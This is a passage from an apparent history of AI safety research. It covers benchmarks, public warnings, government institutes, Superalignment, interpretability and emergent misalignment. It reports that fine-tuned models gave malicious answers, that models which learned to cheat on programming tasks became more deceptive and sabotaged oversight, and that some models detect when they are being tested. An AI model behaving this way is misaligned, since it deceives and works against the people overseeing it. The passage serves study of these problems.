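
Even so, someone else would probably have found RLHF. It combined known techniques, OpenAI had published it in 2017, and any company selling a chatbot would have looked for something like it. The case against scaling is stronger. Christiano agreed, writing that the big argument for a negative impact came from safety-minded people helping to train language models. After GPT-3, Jeff Dean, the head of research at Google, urged the company to pool its computing power and train one giant model, but executives did not act until ChatGPT alarmed them. Leaders at Meta turned down similar requests, and large Chinese companies treated language models as a side project.

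All this suggests that OpenAI was unusually willing to pay for scale, and that without OpenAI the boom might have come a year or more later. Several groups reproduced GPT-2 in 2019, but that is weak evidence to the contrary, because copying a model costs much less than being the first to bet on one a hundred times larger. But Google researchers with no connection to AI safety invented the transformer, the network design that all these models use, and computing was getting cheaper every year, so many more companies would soon have been able to afford a model like GPT-3.

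Anthropic took Christiano's side on RLHF, saying that it "really was" safety research because later methods depended on it. Anthropic's own methods did depend on it, but Christiano also conceded that most of the follow-up research he had planned did not work well on models as weak as GPT-3, so researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else.

### Safetywashing

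If a method can improve both safety and capabilities, a company can present ordinary progress as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, tested how easily this could happen with benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capabilities score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. If *B*ᵢⱼ is the result of model *i* on test *j*, adjusted so that every test has the same average and spread, then the score is a weighted sum:

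*score*ᵢ = *w*₁*B*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*B*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*B*ᵢ₁₂.

The weights *w* are those that best separate the models from one another (the first principal component). The resulting score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and compared that ranking with the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the more capable model is always the safer one, and −100% means it is always the less safe one.

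| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
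| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capabilities more strongly than that adds little to a capability test. Around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capabilities. A company could improve its results on them just by training a larger model, which would also tend to contain more information about weapons.

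Similar-sounding benchmarks can differ greatly. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while another, RMS calibration error, had only 20.1%. The reason is that the Brier score adds together two quantities. If *c* is the model's stated confidence and *P* is how often it is right at that confidence, the score is the average of

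(*P* − *c*)² + *P*(1 − *P*),

and lower is better. Take one model that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time, and another that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero for each. But the second term is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model gets the better score. RMS calibration error uses only the first term.

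Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark should report its correlation with capabilities. They also called alignment theory, the attempt to reason from large risks down to research problems, a counterproductive guide to research. Their results show that people are bad at guessing which benchmarks are independent of capabilities, but don't test the theory's main claims, since none of the benchmarks measures whether a model would behave well only until it could escape control.

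A safety method can still be useful even when there is a high correlation across models. Researchers can hold the model fixed and compare results with and without the method. Kenton and colleagues did this in 2026 when they trained one model with and without a critic. The critic stopped the model from learning to fool its judge, which a ranking of different models by accuracy would not have revealed. Ren and colleagues knew about this defence but doubted that developers would respect it. They pointed to Google DeepMind, which had reported one part of a bias benchmark as a safety result, although the benchmark's designers had included that part only for comparison.

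The InstructGPT result qualifies their conclusion about human preferences. In 2022 people preferred a model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3 itself, so their preferences depended heavily on something other than scale. The chat models in the 2024 study had all been trained to follow instructions or hold conversations, and when every model has had that training, people mostly prefer the more capable one.

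## 2023 and 2024: public warnings and government institutes

In the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn that such systems could lead to catastrophe. Their research on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had helped to make ChatGPT possible. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work in the field. Many people had ignored earlier warnings because they came from philosophers and bloggers, but Hinton and Bengio were harder to ignore. LeCun thought they were wrong. By the end of 2023, Britain and the United States had announced government institutes to test advanced AI.

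### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton had worked on neural networks since the 1970s and had taught Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders. In May 2023 he told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He had just left Google, after ten years there, so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company.

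Hinton's main reason was that digital computers share knowledge far better than brains do. No two brains have the same connections, so people can pass on what they know only by speaking, writing or demonstrating. Copies of a digital neural network are identical, so thousands of them can learn from different data and then combine the changes to their connections, which gives each copy what all the others learned. Bengio (2023) repeats this argument in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* and puts the rate of speech at 39 bits per second. Hinton also noticed that the largest language models had at most about a trillion connections, against 100 trillion in a brain, yet stored far more facts than any person. He thought the models' way of learning might be better than the brain's.

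The point about copying is a good reason to expect machines that matched people to pass them soon after, but it isn't evidence of when they will match people or what they will do afterwards. The comparison of connections is weaker, because language models are trained on vastly more text than anyone could read, as Andrew Ng pointed out in 2015. Their larger store of facts may come from this extra text rather than from better learning.

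Bengio, a professor in Montreal, had read Stuart Russell's book on the control of AI before it came out in 2019. He understood the argument but did not let it affect his own work. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and would probably work quite differently from existing systems, which made it hard to design safety measures for it. He was glad others were studying the problem.

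When ChatGPT appeared, Yoshua Bengio looked for its failures and found some. He had been trying for years to add deliberate reasoning to deep learning, and had argued in his papers that existing methods lacked ingredients for it. But within a month or two he grew impressed, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, reasoned noticeably better, probably with little change except more computing and data. He now estimated, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He told TIME that it was like thinking he was doing good and then learning he had been building a bomb. That year he put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

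Most of Bengio's new evidence was about timing. Russell's case about control was the same in 2023 as in 2019, and Bengio had found it intellectually sound both times. His change of mind is therefore good evidence that progress surprised a leading expert, but weaker evidence that the argument about losing control is correct. Bengio suspected that psychology had played a part, because researchers want to believe that their work does good and so look for reassuring arguments. He admitted that he probably still had biases. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

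### What they did next

Hinton, then 75, said he was getting too old for technical work. He gave interviews, spoke to politicians and urged companies to spend much more on safety research. After he won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, his warnings reached a larger audience. That December he told the BBC there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years.

Bengio moved his research to safety. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, with about $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls a Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals and takes no actions. It could serve as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and blocking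 the action if that probability exceeds a set limit.

The proposal resembles the "tool" AI that Holden Karnofsky favoured in 2012, but companies have since chosen to build agents. The guardrail partly addresses this, since companies could keep selling agents and have the Scientist AI check them. A predictor could still become dangerous if its training rewarded the effects of its predictions, because it might learn to make predictions that bring about those effects. LawZero therefore wants to train it without reference to what happens after people hear its answers. A harder problem is that the guardrail must foresee the results of plans made by an agent that may be more capable than it is. LawZero had about 30 employees in February 2026 and was spending most of its money on computing.

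### LeCun's case

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the idea that AI would take over the world "preposterously ridiculous". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists his estimate of the risk as below 0.01%, under the heading "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI".

Yann LeCun did not think language models would lead to human-level AI. They learn from text, which leaves out most of what a cat or a small child knows about the physical world, and he thought they could not plan properly. He believed that human-level AI would need a different design, and that Bengio's shorter timeline was therefore based on a mistake.

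LeCun also argued that intelligence does not by itself create a desire to dominate. In a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he wrote that humans seek power because they evolved as social animals, and that designers need not build that drive into machines. In an online exchange that year, Russell replied that even a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, an example of Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence. LeCun answered that the robot no longer has this reason once it has delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

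Finally, he expected safety to improve along with the technology, as it had with jet engines. Engineers built jet engines without first proving them safe, then found and corrected the faults over decades. He worried that strict rules on research would leave a few companies in control of AI.

LeCun's argument about language models looks much weaker now than when he made it. In 2022 he said that no model trained on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but chatbots soon answered such questions correctly. Language models have since advanced much faster than he expected. His argument about safeguards is stronger, but it applies to machines whose objectives engineers write down. He has said that language models are hard to control and that a different design should replace them, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that works on one.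 His optimism is therefore mostly about machines that don't exist yet, and it is much less reassuring if language models turn out to be enough.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that many were skilled in machine learning but knew little about the main ideas of AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. Experts tended to see AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. Unfamiliarity may explain part of the disagreement among experts, but it does not explain LeCun's, since he had debated instrumental convergence in public. He and Russell differ on whether people will get the chance to correct their mistakes.

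### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that laboratories and outside experts should use the time to agree on safety rules. If companies did not stop quickly, governments should make them. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Hinton did not sign, because he thought that if Americans stopped, the Chinese would carry on. Yudkowsky refused because he thought six months was far too little and wanted an indefinite worldwide ban.

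No major laboratory paused. Musk himself was setting up a new AI company, xAI, at about the time he signed.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and goes on to compare the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* presents the short wording as a way to help people voice concern about the most severe risks, which many had found difficult to do. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other leading laboratories, including Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei.

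The two documents had different signatories because only the letter contained a request that laboratories could be seen to follow or ignore. The statement did not commit anyone to any action, so Altman could sign it and continue building more powerful models. It was as easy to sign as the open letter of 2015, but signing it meant agreeing that extinction was a serious possibility.

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, said his government was looking at the statement carefully, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her main speech of the year. In July, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work on controlling superintelligence. The statement was only part of the cause, since ChatGPT had already drawn governments' attention to AI. But the statement made its subject respectable enough for a head of government to discuss.

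### What surveys of AI researchers found

Signatures show what some prominent people believe, but not how common the belief is. The best evidence on that comes from surveys of researchers that Katja Grace and others at the forecasting project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2022. The earlier surveys covered only two of these conferences, but researchers from those two gave very similar answers to the others in 2023.

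Respondents to the surveys answered questions about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They assigned probabilities adding up to 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
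| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Even chance of machines that can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance of machines that can do every job | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Wanted a higher priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Researchers' forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the 14 months that included ChatGPT's release. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome did not change, and the mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023. The average researcher was already somewhat worried, and the public warnings of 2023 do not seem to have increased that worry.

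In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of this group gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. More than half of respondents said the alignment problem, as Russell described it, was very important or among the most important problems in the field. Yet they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Of those asked, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

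#### How much the wording matters

Small changes in a question greatly changed the answers. Forecasts of when machines could do every task and when they could do every job were about 70 years apart, although machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Half of the respondents named the year by which machines would have a given chance of doing every task, and the other half gave the chance for a given year. The first group's answers implied an even chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied 34 years.

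The published dates also depend on how the analysts combine the answers. Each respondent *i* gave three pairs of years and probabilities. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve *F*ᵢ(*t*) to them, the probability that the machines exist by year *t*, and then took the average:

*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*.

The forecast is the year when *F*(*t*) reaches 50%. If three people give probabilities of 90%, 40% and 20% for 2047, the average is 50%, so 2047 becomes the group's forecast even though two of the three think it will probably take longer. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

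Three more questions in 2023, each put to a different random group, were directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Probability that … | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

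Losing control is one of several ways AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. The groups were large enough that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Mentioning a particular cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The numbers are too inconsistent to measure the risk, but they suggest that many researchers take it seriously.

An experiment outside the series gave a more extreme result: college graduates who first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, gave estimates of AI's existential risk almost a million times lower than others did. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Grace doubts that this applies to her respondents, because those who had thought most about the subject gave slightly higher numbers than the rest. She also concedes that some respondents may have been thinking more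 of disempowerment than of extinction, which makes "risk of extinction" a misleading summary.

#### Who answered

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part, so the results could be wrong if worried researchers were more willing to answer. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and offered $50. Around 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few people quit when they reached the questions about extinction. The median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is the best check available, and it shows that committed safety researchers did not produce the result, but people who answered may still have differed in some other way from those who didn't.

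The bias could also be in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about AI, because optimists are more likely to enter the field. Researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely than average to respond and gave higher estimates of the risk, so a more representative sample might have been slightly more worried.

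Other surveys found lower numbers. In 2019, 524 researchers from the same two conferences that AI Impacts first used gave a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. These respondents had less-cited work than the people who did not reply and more often worked at universities, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022). In a 2022 study specifically about extinction by 2100, AI experts gave a median of 3%, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 0.38%. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports both results.

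In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% of respondents preferred slower AI progress and 38% preferred faster. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain, but opinion seems to have moved toward caution.

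### The summits and the institutes

Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI safety, and said that companies should not "mark their own homework". In 2023 his government gave £100 million to a new taskforce on advanced AI, led by the investor Ian Hogarth. That November the government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. The attending governments also commissioned a report on the scientific evidence about AI risks, with Bengio as its chair.

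At the summit, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. The United States announced its own institute the same week, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its starting budget was $10 million, much smaller than the British institute's. Several people from the field's early years took government jobs at the institutes. Paul Christiano, who had helped invent RLHF, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024, and the British institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had led the work on debate.

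Neither institute could force companies to cooperate. Politico reported in April 2024 that many companies had not given the British institute access to their most advanced models before release, and a Meta executive said companies were waiting for Britain and the United States to agree on common tests. Access improved later that year, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute, and the two institutes jointly tested new models from both companies.

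At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form an international network of AI safety institutes. Most of the institutes were small. Japan's had about 23 employees, and Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years. Sixteen companies also promised at the summit to publish rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

In January 2025, President Donald Trump cancelled his predecessor's order on AI. The next summit, held in Paris in February, was called the AI Action Summit, and Vice-President JD Vance argued there for growth over safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign its final statement. Days later, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on crime and national security, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not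 on bias or freedom of speech.

In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". Its new duties included opposing foreign rules that burden American companies, although it continued to test models, including Chinese ones. In October 2026 the government renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

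In December 2025 the international network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the British institute as its coordinator.

The renaming changed the British institute less than the American one. It still tests companies' models for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and studies whether the models might escape human control. It publishes Inspect, free software that other researchers use to run such tests, and in July 2025 it started a £15 million fund for alignment research. Its staff also try to break the safeguards companies put on their models. By December 2025 they had succeeded with every system tested, though some newer ones took many hours of expert work.

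## 2023 to 2025: safety research on large language models

For most of its history, AI safety research was about machines that did not exist yet, so researchers reasoned about them in the abstract or used simple substitutes, such as the 2018 debates about pixels. Once companies were selling chatbots that could write software, give advice and argue, researchers could look in real products for the failures they had predicted, and they also found some that few people had expected.

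### Superalignment

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders, and Jan Leike, who had helped to develop RLHF. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company wrote that it had no way to stop a superintelligent AI from "going rogue", and that RLHF would not be enough because it relies on people being able to judge what the AI does. OpenAI was still optimistic, partly because researchers could experiment on existing models. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, and OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

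The team wanted to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power to do part of this work. Other AI systems would help people judge the automated researcher's work and search its behaviour and internal workings for problems. The team would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its checks caught them. The plan depended on people aligning the first automated researcher without its help, though this should be easier than aligning a superintelligence because people could still follow much of what it did.

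### A weak supervisor for a strong model

The team's best-known experiment came out that December. People may one day have to supervise an AI much more capable than themselves, but no such AI existed to test. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the person with a small language model and tried to find out how well it could teach a large one:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers, then used it to label new questions. Some of its labels were wrong.
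2. They fine-tuned the large model on these labels, which means they trained it further on one particular task.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers, to measure the best it could do.

The result is the share of the gap between the two models that the large one recovers:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Suppose the small supervisor gets 60% of questions right, and the large model gets 90% after training on correct answers. If the large model instead gets 75% after training on the supervisor's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or half of the gap. If it copied every label, mistakes included, it would get 60% and recover none of the gap.

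GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 tests of language skills when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2. Burns and colleagues think this was possible because GPT-4 already had most of the skills it needed, and training on the supervisor's labels only had to bring them out. When they changed the training to make GPT-4 more confident in its own answers, even when these contradicted the labels, it recovered nearly 80% of the gap.

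Other tasks were harder. On chess puzzles, large models learned almost nothing from the smallest supervisors, although using a chain of models, each teaching a larger one, helped. The most relevant task was predicting which ChatGPT responses people would prefer, since this is what a reward model does in RLHF. On this task, the student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

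When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. The Alignment Research Center had raised the same concern about an AI that learns to report what a person would believe instead of the information it has. Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes, which is encouraging, but the experiment was probably easier than the real problem. A future model will have read a great deal of human writing, so people may be easier for it to imitate than the small model was for GPT-4. GPT-4 had also read text by people who could do these tasks, but no such text exists for tasks beyond human ability.

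According to the theoretical analysis in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), weak-to-strong generalization requires a supervisor that itself generalizes well and is well calibrated, and too much training makes the strong model fit the supervisor's errors. Alignment researchers worry most about cases where human judgement is poor, so weak-to-strong generalization alone is unlikely to solve their problem.

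### The end of the team

By the time the experiment came out, Sutskever had stopped working at OpenAI, though he had not yet resigned. As a board member, he had voted in November to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the firing. He and Leike resigned in the same week in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work.

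The team never received anything close to 20% of the computing power, according to six people familiar with its work whom Kahn (2024) interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI's leaders also repeatedly refused its requests for extra chips. The promise had been vague, and one source said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. Five sources said the shortage got worse after the attempt to fire Altman, when the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for more. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. All six sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

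Leike explained his resignation in posts on X. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for crucial research. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and described an approach based on rigorous testing and learning from experience, but did not address the shortage of computing power. Leike's team had also been running experiments on existing models. Leike joined Anthropic later that month, and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June.

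Some of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their OpenAI shares. Departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox reported this, Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

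On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six did not give their names. They argued that companies know a lot about the risks of their systems that they don't have to tell the public. Laws that protect whistleblowers mostly cover illegal activity, and many of these risks were not yet regulated. The letter asked companies to make four promises:

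- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money that an employee has earned;
- to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization;
- to support open criticism, as long as employees protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last promise is probably the hardest for a company to make, because employees would decide when the other channels had failed. The signatories agreed that employees should first use an anonymous process if an adequate one existed. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

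### Looking for features inside a model

While Superalignment's main experiment was about supervising a model from outside, researchers at Anthropic worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside one. Their work was in mechanistic interpretability, the branch concerned with identifying what each part of a neural network does. The network's basic units, called neurons, were hard to interpret one at a time because they often seemed to respond to several unrelated things.

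In October 2023 Anthropic published results from a different approach. It trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the first network's activity in simpler terms. At any moment, the activity in one layer is a long list of numbers, *x*. The autoencoder approximates it as a sum:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ.

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activity, called a feature, and *f* is how strongly that feature is active. Training penalizes the autoencoder both for inaccuracy and for using many features at once, so for any piece of text almost all *f* values are zero. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to work out what it represents. In a very small language model, Anthropic found thousands of features, including some for DNA sequences and legal language.

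In May 2024, Anthropic reported finding millions of features, or internal patterns that correspond to concepts, in its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active when the text was about the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers turned this feature up, Claude mentioned the bridge in unrelated answers and claimed to be the bridge. They also found features connected with deception, flattery and security flaws in computer code.

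Steering means turning a feature up or down. The researcher adds a multiple of the feature, *αd*, to the model's activity, *x*, as it runs. This is a stronger test than observation. A feature that is active whenever a model lies could represent the topic of lying, but if adding it makes an honest model lie, it helps cause the lie.

In 2025 Robert Wiblin of the podcast 80,000 Hours estimated that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. The approach attracted so many people partly because looking inside a model might give warning of Nick Bostrom's treacherous turn, which tests of behaviour can miss. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several nonprofits and many universities.

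### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and receives code with a security flaw. On eight selected questions about other subjects, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Models trained this way praised dictators and recommended crimes. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Researchers soon used features to help explain the failure, which had surprised many in the field.

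"Emergent Misalignment" (2025) reported that training a language model to write insecure code also made it misaligned on unrelated tasks. Most of this misalignment disappeared when the requests in the training data asked for the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't be the cause. The difference seems to be what the examples imply about the assistant, because only an incompetent or malicious one would give insecure code to someone who had not asked for it.

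Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance, mathematics or other subjects had the same effect. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. The effect also appeared in models without safety training, so it can't come only from losing that training.

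Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after the fine-tuning. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, steered the model with each, and found ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. The most important represented what they called a toxic persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Some reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona". These results suggest that the fine-tuning made the model act like a kind of character who gives bad answers on any subject, rather than teaching it a separate bad habit for each one.

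Further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to completely suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. More realistic training had a weaker effect. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks did not become broadly malicious, although they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

Later experiments supported the idea that the character is in the model before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a small set of directions in a model's activity shared across four unrelated kinds of bad training data. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been trained on bad data raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

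Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such characters in a million web documents of the kind used to train language models. The texts most closely connected with the harmful features were often stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on invented questions and answers based on these stories reliably made a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on the stories themselves did not, so training on a villain's answers seems to matter more than training on text about villains. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a further explanation, that the training also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct.

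The measured rates of misalignment are less reliable than they appear. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored one set of responses with different AI judges and scoring rules, and the rate varied from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but unusual text, and found rates of 5.9% for text about unpopular tastes in art and 4.5% for text about excrement. A reported rate of 5% may therefore reflect little more than unfamiliar training data. Unfamiliar data can't explain the whole phenomenon, because the rates in the persona experiments were much higher, and the security-course examples contained nearly the same text as the harmful ones.

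### Google DeepMind gives up on full understanding

The persona experiments used interpretability to explain one behaviour, but researchers had originally hoped to understand a model well enough to guarantee it was safe. Neel Nanda, who led Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and had signed the Right to Warn letter, told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. In a passage that readers discussed in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said that models were too complex and messy for the strong guarantees some people wanted, though interpretability had already been useful for safety.

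Nanda's team turned to pragmatic interpretability partly because simpler methods repeatedly worked better. In March 2025 the team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than linear probes, which are basic classifiers trained directly on a model's activity, and it cut back its work on autoencoders. In a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda also cited research at Anthropic on models that can detect when they are being tested, where simple steering had worked better than more complicated techniques.

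His other reason was that a researcher who wants to understand a whole network has no clear way to tell whether an explanation is right. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommended choosing a task that has some connection to a real safety goal and on which researchers can measure progress with today's models. They should try the easiest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and invent new ones only if those fail. Researchers could still explore out of curiosity, but with a time limit and a measurable task at the end.

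Mechanistic interpretability already had critics. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the views of grantmakers and Anthropic's leaders, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Others thought Google DeepMind had now gone too far in the opposite direction. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that projects that mainly produce understanding will die out if researchers judge every project by whether it changes a model's behaviour better than simple methods do.

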